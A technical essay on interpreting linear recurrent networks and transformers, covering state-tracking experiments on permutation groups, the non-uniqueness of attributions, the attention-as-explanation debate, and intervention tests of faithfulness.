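In each shuffling task, the network reads a list of moves and reports where one particular object is after each move. Each task uses only two different moves. The hardest task is S5, which covers all 120 ways of rearranging five objects. One move swaps two objects and the other shifts all five one place round a circle, and together they can produce every rearrangement. S4 is the same with four objects. In A5, one move shifts three objects round a circle and the other shifts five, and they can produce only the 60 rearrangements that amount to an even number of swaps. Howe also included parity and counting modulo 3.

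Howe's results agree with the rule that moving five objects takes four reflections per token. On S5 with three reflections, the networks gave the right position only about 28% of the time, even at the training length. With four, they were always right.

Siems and colleagues needed only two reflections for S4 and A5. Howe attributes this to their networks' output, which was the whole arrangement. The rotations of a cube can represent the 24 arrangements of four objects, with each object as a long diagonal of the cube, and any rotation in three dimensions takes at most two reflections. But some rotations swap a diagonal's ends while leaving it in place. A linear readout that reports one object's position can't give the same answer for a vector and its opposite for all four diagonals. The number of reflections a network needs therefore depends on its required output as well as on the shuffles.

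Howe trained each network on 4,000 strings of 32 moves, with five random starts per setting, and tested it on strings of 512 moves. The table gives median accuracy at the 512th move. At the 32nd move, the median was 1.00 for all these networks, with or without the added vector.

| Task | Reflections per token | Guessing | With added vector | Without it | Vector set to zero after training | Runs restored |
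|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5 of 5 |
| S4 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 4 of 5 |
| A5 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4 of 5 |
| S5 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 5 of 5 |
| Modulo 3 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 2 of 5 |

With the added vector, accuracy on the long strings was no better than guessing. Without it, the networks were still perfect at 512 moves on everything except counting modulo 3. Howe then set the vector to zero in the networks that had trained with it, without training them further. This restored high accuracy in 18 of the 20 runs on the first four tasks. The reflections had learned the right moves, and the added vector was causing the errors on long strings.

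A tiny parity network shows how an addition can do this. Its state is 1 or −1, and each 1 in the string flips the sign. Each 0 should leave the state unchanged but instead adds 0.02. In 32 steps the additions total at most 0.64, too little to make −1 positive. But after 60 zeros in a row, −1 has become 0.2, and the network gives the wrong answer. Deleting the addition fixes the network completely.

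Before the main experiments, Howe recorded a prediction that the networks used the added vectors to get short strings right, so removing the vectors would ruin accuracy even at 32 moves. Removing them did not ruin accuracy at 32 moves in any of the 49 runs that had learned the training length, and Howe withdrew the explanation.

Howe also trained the network as usual from an exact solution, with reflections chosen by hand to perform the moves and the added vectors set to zero. The added vectors grew steadily, and accuracy at 512 moves fell from 1.00 to 0.50 on parity and 0.23 on S5. Networks with the same start but no added vector stayed at 1.00. So training leads away from an exact solution when the network has added vectors, in addition to never coming across one.

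Howe's tentative explanation is that training keeps favoring larger logits even when every answer is already right. Reflections preserve the length of the state, so the state can grow only through the additions. The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because training can also enlarge the logits by increasing the readout weights.

The repair was much less reliable in layers with more reflections than they needed. On parity with two or four reflections per token, setting the vector to zero restored only one or two runs in five. Howe thinks the spare reflections adapt to the added vectors, so the network no longer works when either is missing. This is a serious limitation for interpretation, because practical networks have a lot of spare capacity.

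Counting modulo 3 went wrong even without the added vector. With four reflections, the median accuracy at 512 moves was 0.00, although some runs reached 1.00. A score well below guessing suggests that the error from a slightly wrong rotation built up steadily. An error of 0.25 degrees per move, for example, would add up to 128 degrees after 512 moves, which is more than the 120 degrees between neighbouring positions. The networks for A5 did well even though A5 has no swap, which counts against Howe's earlier suspicion that a swap among the moves kept a solution exact. It is still not known why the shuffles stay accurate when counting modulo 3 doesn't.

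The paper is an unreviewed preprint dated July 2026. Its only author, Howe, logged the predictions in the project's own repository instead of with a third party. All 202 runs took about 53 minutes on one graphics card, so other researchers could easily repeat them.

Howe's evidence that the networks contain the exact automaton is also indirect, since it consists of accuracy on long strings. Howe reports comparing matrices with the correct permutations only for the hand-built networks. A direct check would be simple because there are only two moves, each with its own matrix. In the directions the network uses, applying the swap twice should give the identity, as should applying the five-object move five times.

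### Errors that a linear update can't correct

That direct check is worth having because an affine recurrent network that preserves its states can't correct errors along the directions that separate them, as Chung, Choi and Kim prove in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*. In the simplest case, a token should change nothing, so its map h → Wh + b leaves two different states s and s′ where they are. Subtracting one state's equation from the other's gives W(s − s′) = s − s′. W also multiplies any error in the state, so an error along the line between s and s′ never shrinks.

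Chung and colleagues also measured how distinguishable the states remained as trained networks read longer strings. Accuracy collapsed at about the length where the states became too hard for the trained readout to tell apart. An analyst could use this result to predict when a network will fail.

Removing the added vector doesn't exempt Howe's networks from the theorem, because a purely linear map is a special case of an affine one. Their accuracy at 512 moves shows only that their errors are small. For example, a network that counts modulo 3 correctly for 512 moves could still be off by about 0.1 degrees per move. If an analyst rounds its matrix to an exact rotation, the result describes an idealised machine, and the real network will eventually depart from it. The GRUs that Howe trained for comparison handled long strings on every task, as expected from their nonlinear updates.

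An added vector isn't harmful in every linear network. Howe cites earlier comparisons in which recurrences without one performed better on long strings, but they also changed other parts of the architecture. PD-SSM, a design with sparse transition matrices, has an added vector and still tracks S5 exactly on strings longer than those in training. Each column of its matrices has a single nonzero entry, whose position shows where the contents of the corresponding coordinate go next. Such matrices are much easier to read than dense ones, because most changes of basis would destroy the sparsity. In a language model, the added vectors carry the content of the text, so Howe proposes removing them only to look for a hidden solution.

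### How transformers follow the same shuffles

A transformer has no transition matrices, so an analyst has to infer its procedure in other ways. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on sequences of 100 shuffles of three or five objects. After each shuffle, the models had to give the whole arrangement.

They considered four procedures. First, a model could apply one more shuffle in each layer. Second, for three objects, it could use a shortcut that needs the same number of layers however long the sequence is. Third, it could combine neighbouring shuffles in the first layer, neighbouring pairs in the second, and so on. After k layers, each position would cover the last 2ᵏ shuffles, so seven layers would be enough for 100. Fourth, it could work out whether the total number of swaps is even or odd, which rules out half the arrangements,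 and then identify the right one among those left by combining groups of shuffles.

To tell these apart, Li and colleagues changed the first shuffle in a sequence, then restored the original internal vectors at the first t positions of one layer. In a model that combines groups, information about the first shuffle moves towards the end of the sequence in steps that double in length, so the number of restored positions needed to repair the answer should also roughly double from layer to layer. They also trained linear readouts on each layer to see where the arrangement, and whether the number of swaps was even or odd, could first be decoded.

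Some models matched the grouping procedure, and others matched the version that first computes whether the number of swaps is even or odd. None showed signs of applying the shuffles one at a time. In some cases, models learned different procedures when only the order of their training data differed. Models that used the grouping procedure were generally more accurate on long sequences, but the accuracy of both kinds dropped steeply not far beyond the training length. Li and colleagues could also get a model to learn the even-or-odd version by first training it to predict only whether the number of swaps was even or odd.

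These findings are impressive given that nobody designed the models to be interpretable. Li and colleagues say that their tests give necessary but not sufficient conditions, and that the real mechanism is probably more complicated. The grouping procedure relies on associativity, the same property that lets processors run linear recurrences in parallel, so a transformer can learn to multiply shuffles without matrices that represent them.

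A single recurrent layer is easier to interpret in one respect, because it has to update its state one token at a time. Its architecture thus settles a question that Li's group needed several experiments to answer, and the analyst only has to find out which states the layer distinguishes and how it encodes them. This advantage shrinks with several layers. Krohn and Rhodes proved in 1965 that one can build every finite automaton from a few kinds of simple machine, each feeding into the next, and *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* uses this result to assign the simple machines to layers. But an automaton can have more than one such decomposition, so knowing which automaton a stack of layers implements doesn't show which part of the computation each layer does.

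### Few symbols, one layer and a known answer

Researchers can also find an automaton that a network never learned. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, X (2026) trained small transformers on sequences from a hidden Markov model with four states. X sorted the transformers' internal vectors into four clusters and counted the moves between clusters to estimate transition probabilities, which could then be compared with the true ones. In the table below, a mismatch of zero means a perfect match.

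| How clearly the symbols reveal the state | Trained | Untrained | Shuffled clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 |
| Less clearly | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 |
| Hardly at all | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 |

In the easiest case, the trained transformer did well, but one with random weights did almost as well because the input already reveals much of the structure. Training made a clear difference only in the middle case. Howe's test is less likely to mistake an untrained model for a trained one, because random reflections wouldn't give the right positions after 512 moves.

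X also needed the true hidden states to decide which cluster was which. The other successes also depended on a known answer. Foerster's group knew that their network had to count, Howe knew which moves the reflections should perform, and Li's group had worked out four candidate procedures in advance. Nobody has such an answer for text. The Text8 ISAN meets the assumptions of the theorems about weighted automata, apart from rounding, but an analyst learns from this only that it is a machine with at most 217 states, not which relations between the 27 matrices to look for.

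The search also gets harder quickly as the number of symbols grows. With two matrices, there are only four products of two and eight of three, so an analyst can look at all of them. With 27 matrices, there are 729 products of two and 19,683 of three. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would give 2.5 billion products of two.

The recurrent layers in current language models compute their matrices from the text so far. This means there is no fixed list of matrices to multiply, and the equivalence with weighted automata no longer applies. An analyst could still look for a simple machine in one head, for instance by checking whether its matrices fall into a few clusters, but would first need some idea of what the head is tracking.

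## Whether an exact breakdown is an explanation

An analyst who can't find a network's algorithm can still divide a single output among the inputs. In a linear recurrence, the inputs' contributions add up exactly to the output and don't depend on the choice of basis, so the analyst doesn't need to find good coordinates first. But adding up exactly is a weak requirement. An accountant can split a firm's costs among its departments in several ways that give the right total, and the total doesn't show which split predicts the savings from closing a department. Dividing an output among inputs has the same problem, which gets worse in larger and deeper models.

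### Moving the origin

A change of basis multiplies the state by a matrix. An analyst can also add a constant vector c to every state, which moves the origin of the coordinates. The predictions stay the same if the starting state becomes h_0 + c, the readout constant r becomes r − Rc, and each token's added vector b becomes

b + c − Wc

where W is that token's matrix. This follows from the update rule. The new state has to be Wh + b + c, but multiplying the shifted old state by W gives only Wh + Wc, so the added vector has to make up the difference. The contributions do change, because each of them starts from an added vector.

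In the two-number model that reads "a b a", suppose c is (1, 0) and the output is the first number of the state. The vector for a changes from (1, 0) to (2, −1), and the vector for b changes from (0, 1) to (0.5, 1). The later tokens turn the first a's vector into (1, −1) and then (−1, 1), so the first a now contributes −1 to the output instead of 0.

| Source | Original origin | Shifted origin | Change in output on reading the token |
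|---|---|---|---|
| First a | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Last a | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Starting state | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Readout constant | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Output | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The last column divides the output exactly in another way, based on the outputs after each token, which are 1, 0.5 and 2. Here b counts against the final output, while in the other two divisions it counts in favour. Foerster and colleagues described a breakdown of this sort for LSTMs as "exact, but not unique", and the same is true of the contributions in their own network. If slightly larger matrices absorb the added vectors, as in their analysis of the bracket network, the unrolled sum even assigns the whole output to the starting state.

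Image classifiers have a similar problem. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) trained a small network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel and made a second network with the same weights, changing the constants in the first layer to cancel the shift, so both networks made the same predictions. For example, a unit with a weight of 2 and a constant of 1 outputs 2 for a pixel of 0.5. After the shift, the pixel is −0.5 and the constant is 3, so the unit still outputs 2, but the pixel's share, its weight times its value, changes from 1 to −1.

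Plain gradient maps were the same for both networks. The methods that failed assign each input a share of the output, and these shares are supposed to add up to the whole output. One of them is layer-wise relevance propagation, which MambaLRP adapts. The difference makes sense because a gradient only describes how the output would change, while computing shares requires measuring each input from some reference point.

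One reply is to fix the reference point in advance. Kindermans and colleagues found that measuring from a completely black image gave identical maps for both networks, because the constant added to every image also shifted the value of a black pixel. When they added a checkerboard pattern instead, the maps no longer matched. A method that estimates its reference from how the data vary passed both tests.

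For the ISAN, there is some reason to keep the origin that training found. When the state is zero, the logits are just r, and the resulting probabilities are close to the overall letter frequencies. Most shifts of the origin would destroy this match. A shift in one of the 189 directions that the readout ignores would preserve it, but would generally spoil the match between R b[x] and the bigram frequencies. A zero state in this network therefore amounts to having no information about the preceding text, which makes it a sensible baseline for contributions. The equations don't guarantee that other trained networks will have an origin with this property.

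It is safer to compare whole inputs. If the first a in "a b a" becomes a b, the output rises from 2 to 3, and this difference of 1 is the same in all coordinates. Liang and colleagues use such a difference as the total to be divided in DeltaTrace, which compares a prompt with a masked version of itself. The analyst still has to choose a reference, and another filler token could give other results. But it is much easier to justify a replacement text than a point in a 216-dimensional space, and a reader can judge whether the comparison is relevant. (Dividing the difference among several masked tokens still takes a rule, such as averaging over the orders in which they could change.)

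### What the matrix leaves out about gates

Even with an agreed origin, a matrix computed from the input shows what a layer carried forward but not what made the layer carry it. Suppose a layer computes

y = g(x₁) x₂

where g is a gate that depends on the first token, and x₂ is 3. If the gate is 0.9, the output is 2.7. The row of the token-to-token matrix is then (0, 0.9), which assigns the whole output to the second token. But if a different first token lowers the gate to 0.1, the output falls to 0.3. The token with an entry of zero therefore controls 2.4 of the 2.7.

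In Mamba this affects every weight between two different positions. Written out with the step sizes, the weight of token j in the output at position i is

α(i, j) = C_i exp(A (Δ_(j+1) + … + Δ_i)) Δ_j b_j

*The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* makes explicit that each step size depends on the layer's input at its own position. A token between j and i can therefore nearly erase what token j added to the state, as in the earlier three-token example, but the only sign of this in the matrix is a small entry for token j. The ISAN has the same limitation even though it has no gates, because each letter's matrix acts on everything before it, while the letter's contribution includes only the effect of the vector it adds.

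This matters for ordinary questions about text. Liang and colleagues give the example of a passage that mentions both the playwright William Shakespeare and the composer William Walton, followed by a question about "the author of the play". That phrase determines which name is the answer. A method that freezes the attention weights and gates may give nearly all the credit to the name that the model copied, even though changing the phrase would change the answer.

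DeltaTrace assigns gates a share of the change in output between a run and a reference run. If the reference has a gate of 0.1 and a second token of 0, the output changes by 2.7, and DeltaTrace's averaging rule assigns 1.5 of this to the second token and 1.2 to the gate. If the reference keeps the second token at 3, the output changes by 2.4, and the rule assigns all of it to the gate.

One defense of frozen matrices is that they are meant for a narrower question. When a model copies a string, an analyst may only want to know where each copied token came from, and can read that from the frozen weights. An analyst can also break down the gates. Mamba computes each step size by applying a smooth increasing function, log(1 + eᶻ), to a number z that is linear in the vector entering the recurrence. The analyst can therefore divide z exactly among the parts of that vector and list which parts enlarged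 the step. This restores much of the missing information, but the analyst must then read two breakdowns together, and the second is exact only for z, not for the step size.

### The dispute over attention

Researchers argued about a very similar issue before Mamba existed. LSTM classifiers often included an attention layer, which averages the hidden states using weights that sum to 1, and people used these weights to explain predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019) argued against this practice in *Attention is not Explanation*. They found that the weights often did not correlate with gradient-based measures of importance, and that very different weights could give the same prediction.

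Different weights can produce the same output. If three words have the values 1, 1 and 0, the weights (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) both give a weighted sum of 0.9, even though the largest weight falls on a different word in each.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the evidence about correlations but not the argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each text, ignoring the trained part of the model that computes the weights. This gave them a lot of freedom, since an average film review has 179 tokens and the classifier reduces them to one number. Wiegreffe and Pinter also said that attention should provide *an* explanation, and that other explanations don't refute it.

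They first tested LSTM classifiers by replacing the learned attention weights with equal weights for all tokens. This made almost no difference on two collections of news articles, so they dropped those collections, reasoning that attention can't explain much in a model that doesn't need it. They also trained the same model from eight random starts. For one class of hospital patients, the attention weights varied so much between runs that finding another set of weights was not surprising.

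Next they trained a whole model to make nearly the same predictions as the original with attention weights as different as possible, which is harder than changing the weights one text at a time. They found alternatives, but less extreme ones than Jain and Wallace had. To check whether the alternatives were as good as the original weights, they gave the weights to a simpler model that looks at each word separately. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of true cases a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right. A perfect score is 1.

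| Weights given to the word-by-word model | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the alternative LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On three of the four tasks, the alternative weights are much worse than the original ones. This shows that the original weights pick out informative words, but not that they explain the LSTM. On the anaemia task, the alternative weights work just as well, which also favours Jain and Wallace.

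*Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) distinguishes a plausible explanation, which convinces people, from a faithful one, which reflects what the model does. It describes a test in which Serrano and Smith removed tokens and measured how soon the model changed its decision. Rankings that combined each attention weight with its gradient predicted the change better than rankings based on the weights alone. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists other fixes, including one that accounts for the size of the vectors that the weights multiply.

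Mamba's token-to-token matrices went through much the same repairs within about a year. Mamba-Attribution used gradients, and LaTIM used vector lengths. *Order in the Court* also mentions that Bastings and Filippova asked why anyone should worry about the faithfulness of attention when other measures of importance already exist. For Mamba, the best answer is probably that the matrices show the route information takes inside a layer, which a score for each input word doesn't.

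### A million exact numbers

The Text8 ISAN has 27 matrices of 216 by 216 numbers, or about 1.26 million numbers. All of them are available and the update has no nonlinear function, but nobody can hold that many numbers in mind. Whether such a model counts as transparent depends on the definition of transparency.

Lipton's essay *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) separates transparency of the entire model, which it calls simulatability, from transparency of the individual components, which it calls decomposability. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) describes a model as simulatable if a person can reasonably inspect all of it at once and calculate its output for a given input. Even a simple method can produce a model too large for this, so the paper limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable.

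The ISAN fails this test by a wide margin. Each character takes 46,656 multiplications. At one multiplication per second, a person would need about 13 hours per character, or about six days without a break to predict what follows "annual reve".

The ISAN fits decomposability better, though not completely. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) defines decomposability as the ability to explain each part of a model, including its inputs, parameters and calculations, and requires every input to be readily interpretable. The ISAN's inputs are letters, which are easy to interpret, and its calculation divides into contributions. Its parameters fit the definition less well, because a single entry of a matrix means nothing without a basis. In Mamba, the inputs are also a problem, because a middle layer receives vectors from the layers below instead of words.

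The best reply is that an analyst rarely needs the whole model at once. To compare "revenue" with "reverse", it is enough to know how far the logit for "n" exceeds the logit for "r" after " reve". Multiplying out the matrices for these five characters gives this gap as

w · h + k

where h is the state before the space, w is a vector of 216 numbers and k is a constant. The same w and k apply to every possible earlier text. An analyst could compute the state after each word in a dictionary and rank the words by how strongly they favour "revenue". This reduces over a million numbers to 217 for one precise question, without any approximation. The individual entries of w still have no obvious meaning, but the ranking might.

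A good basis can shrink a model even further. In the right coordinates, the 35-unit bracket network of Foerster and colleagues effectively uses only 24 dimensions, and only four numbers in its state are nonzero at a time. Two mark the current depths for the two kinds of bracket, and the other two mark the depths one step earlier, which the network had to output. A person can easily simulate this by moving markers along two rows. The network's small size alone wouldn't have made that possible, because in the coordinates that training produced, it looks like a block of arbitrary numbers.

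Supporters of interpretable design often cite Rudin's 2019 argument. As Tull and colleagues summarise it, explanations made after training are often problematic, so decisions about bail, loans or hiring should come from models whose structure is meaningful from the outside. Such a model serves as its own explanation, and in many cases it performs as well as an opaque one.

The ISAN meets only part of this standard. Its breakdown needs no approximation, and its largest version matched an LSTM on Text8. But Rudin's argument applies best to models whose parts already have meanings, such as a linear model that adds up points for income and existing debts. Tull and colleagues say that any interpretation must be added to a model's formal structure, and they count linear and rule-based models as the usual examples of models that come with an interpretation. The 216 numbers in the ISAN's state have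 no given meanings. Removing the nonlinear function made it easier to look for their meanings, as in the bracket network, but didn't supply them.

### Many layers

Contributions also become harder to interpret when a model has several recurrent layers. A token ten positions back can reach the output of a second layer by 11 routes, one for each position its information can occupy after the first layer. With 24 layers there are about 93 million routes. As long as everything is linear, multiplying the layers' matrices adds up all these routes exactly, but the result is less informative because one entry can be the sum of many large effects that nearly cancel.

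Nonlinear layers between the recurrences cause a deeper problem. Suppose a unit receives 3 from one token and −2 from another, then applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The total is 1, so the output is 1. If the analyst freezes ReLU at its slope of 1, the tokens' shares are 3 and −2, which add up to the output. But subtracting the first token's share leaves −2, whereas the unit would output 0 if that token were removed.

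The analyst could instead define each share as the effect of removing that token. Removing the first token lowers the output by 1 and removing the second raises it by 2, so the shares are 1 and −2. They add up to −1, but the output is 1. After a nonlinear layer, an analyst generally has to choose between shares that add up to the output and shares that predict the effect of removing each token. In a linear layer whose weights don't depend on the input, the same shares do both.

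The choice of nonlinear function also affects how accurate the breakdown is. When Pitorro and Treviso replaced the SiLU activation after Mamba-2's convolution with ReLU and trained the model further, the error of their token-by-token breakdown in the last third of the layers rose to 1.07, compared with 0.54 for SiLU after the same further training. Translation quality was also slightly lower with ReLU. Pitorro and Treviso warn that people who rely too much on such breakdowns may mistake a partial explanation for the model's full reasoning, and that this false confidence can hide biases.

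The shares DeltaTrace assigns to tokens always add up exactly to the measured difference between its two runs, even across nonlinear layers. The method needs only two forward runs and one backward pass, and took about 11 seconds for 16 test examples. But the shares are exact only for the comparison between those two runs, and DeltaTrace doesn't guarantee that each share predicts what would happen if only that token changed.

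### Predicting the effect of a change

Researchers increasingly judge breakdowns by whether they predict the effects of interventions. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes this a definition with two conditions. The scores must predict the observed effects of a stated set of interventions within some tolerance, and the interventions must produce inputs or internal states that the model's training covered. An intervention can change the input, for example by masking a token, or change an internal variable that represents a concept.

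On this definition, whether the contributions in a linear recurrence are faithful depends on the intervention. If the analyst subtracts a contribution from the state, the prediction is exactly right, but if the analyst deletes the token, it can be wrong. Deleting the last a from "a b a" lowers the output from 2 to 0.5, although that token contributes only 1, because the deletion also removes its swap. The change-in-output column correctly gives 1.5 here, but it is only guaranteed to be right about deletion for the last token.

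*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, includes a test in large transformers. A reward model scores answers, and developers use the scores to train language models. The test divided a score among 64 components, the attention and feed-forward parts of 32 layers, according to what each added to the final vector. It then disturbed each component in turn and measured how much the score changed. If the breakdown predicted these effects, the ranking of components by their share of the score would agree with the ranking by measured change.

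The shares in the breakdown did not match the effects of disturbing each part. The average rank correlation between them was −0.256 for the model Skywork. For a second model, ArmoRM, it was −0.282 on helpfulness, 0.125 on correctness and 0.075 on safety. In one Skywork example, the last layer's feed-forward part had the largest share, at 5.60, but disturbing the first layer's feed-forward part had the largest effect, at 30.31.

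Part of this is expected. If an early component writes 1 and a later one reads it and writes 5, their direct shares are 1 and 5, but removing the early component removes the whole 6. This doesn't explain why disturbing the late layers hardly mattered. Those layers may add nearly the same large amount for every text, which would count in a breakdown measured from zero but not in a comparison between inputs. Each correlation also comes from a single pair of answers, so the exact values mean little. The library's advice to use the breakdown for exploring and an intervention for supporting a causal claim is still reasonable.

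The same issue arises when a language model writes out its reasoning before answering, because part of the prompt's influence on the answer passes through that reasoning. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) compares attributions that follow these indirect routes with ones that only link the answer directly to earlier tokens. In tests that changed the input of two small transformers, the attributions that followed indirect routes scored better in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average. A breakdown of a single step can therefore be correct and still miss much of the prompt's influence.

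A method that finds the right evidence still needs an intervention test. When Liang and colleagues compared seven methods on HotpotQA with an attention-only model, a version of relevance propagation for transformers found all the supporting facts in 87.5% of questions, the highest share of any method. But it did worst of the seven when they deleted the tokens it ranked highest and measured how quickly the response's score fell. The comparison used only 48 questions, but the result fits the distinction between a plausible explanation and a faithful one.

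Deletion tests have their own weakness, which the second condition in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* addresses. A prompt full of end-of-sequence markers is unlike normal text, so the model may react to the strange input as well as to the missing words. Setting the ISAN's state to zeros has the same problem. The network learns its own starting state, so its state may never have been near zero during training, and its predictions from zero needn't be sensible, even though the arithmetic is exact. Developers could reduce this problem in any architecture, whether or not its recurrence is linear, by including masked texts or reset states in training.
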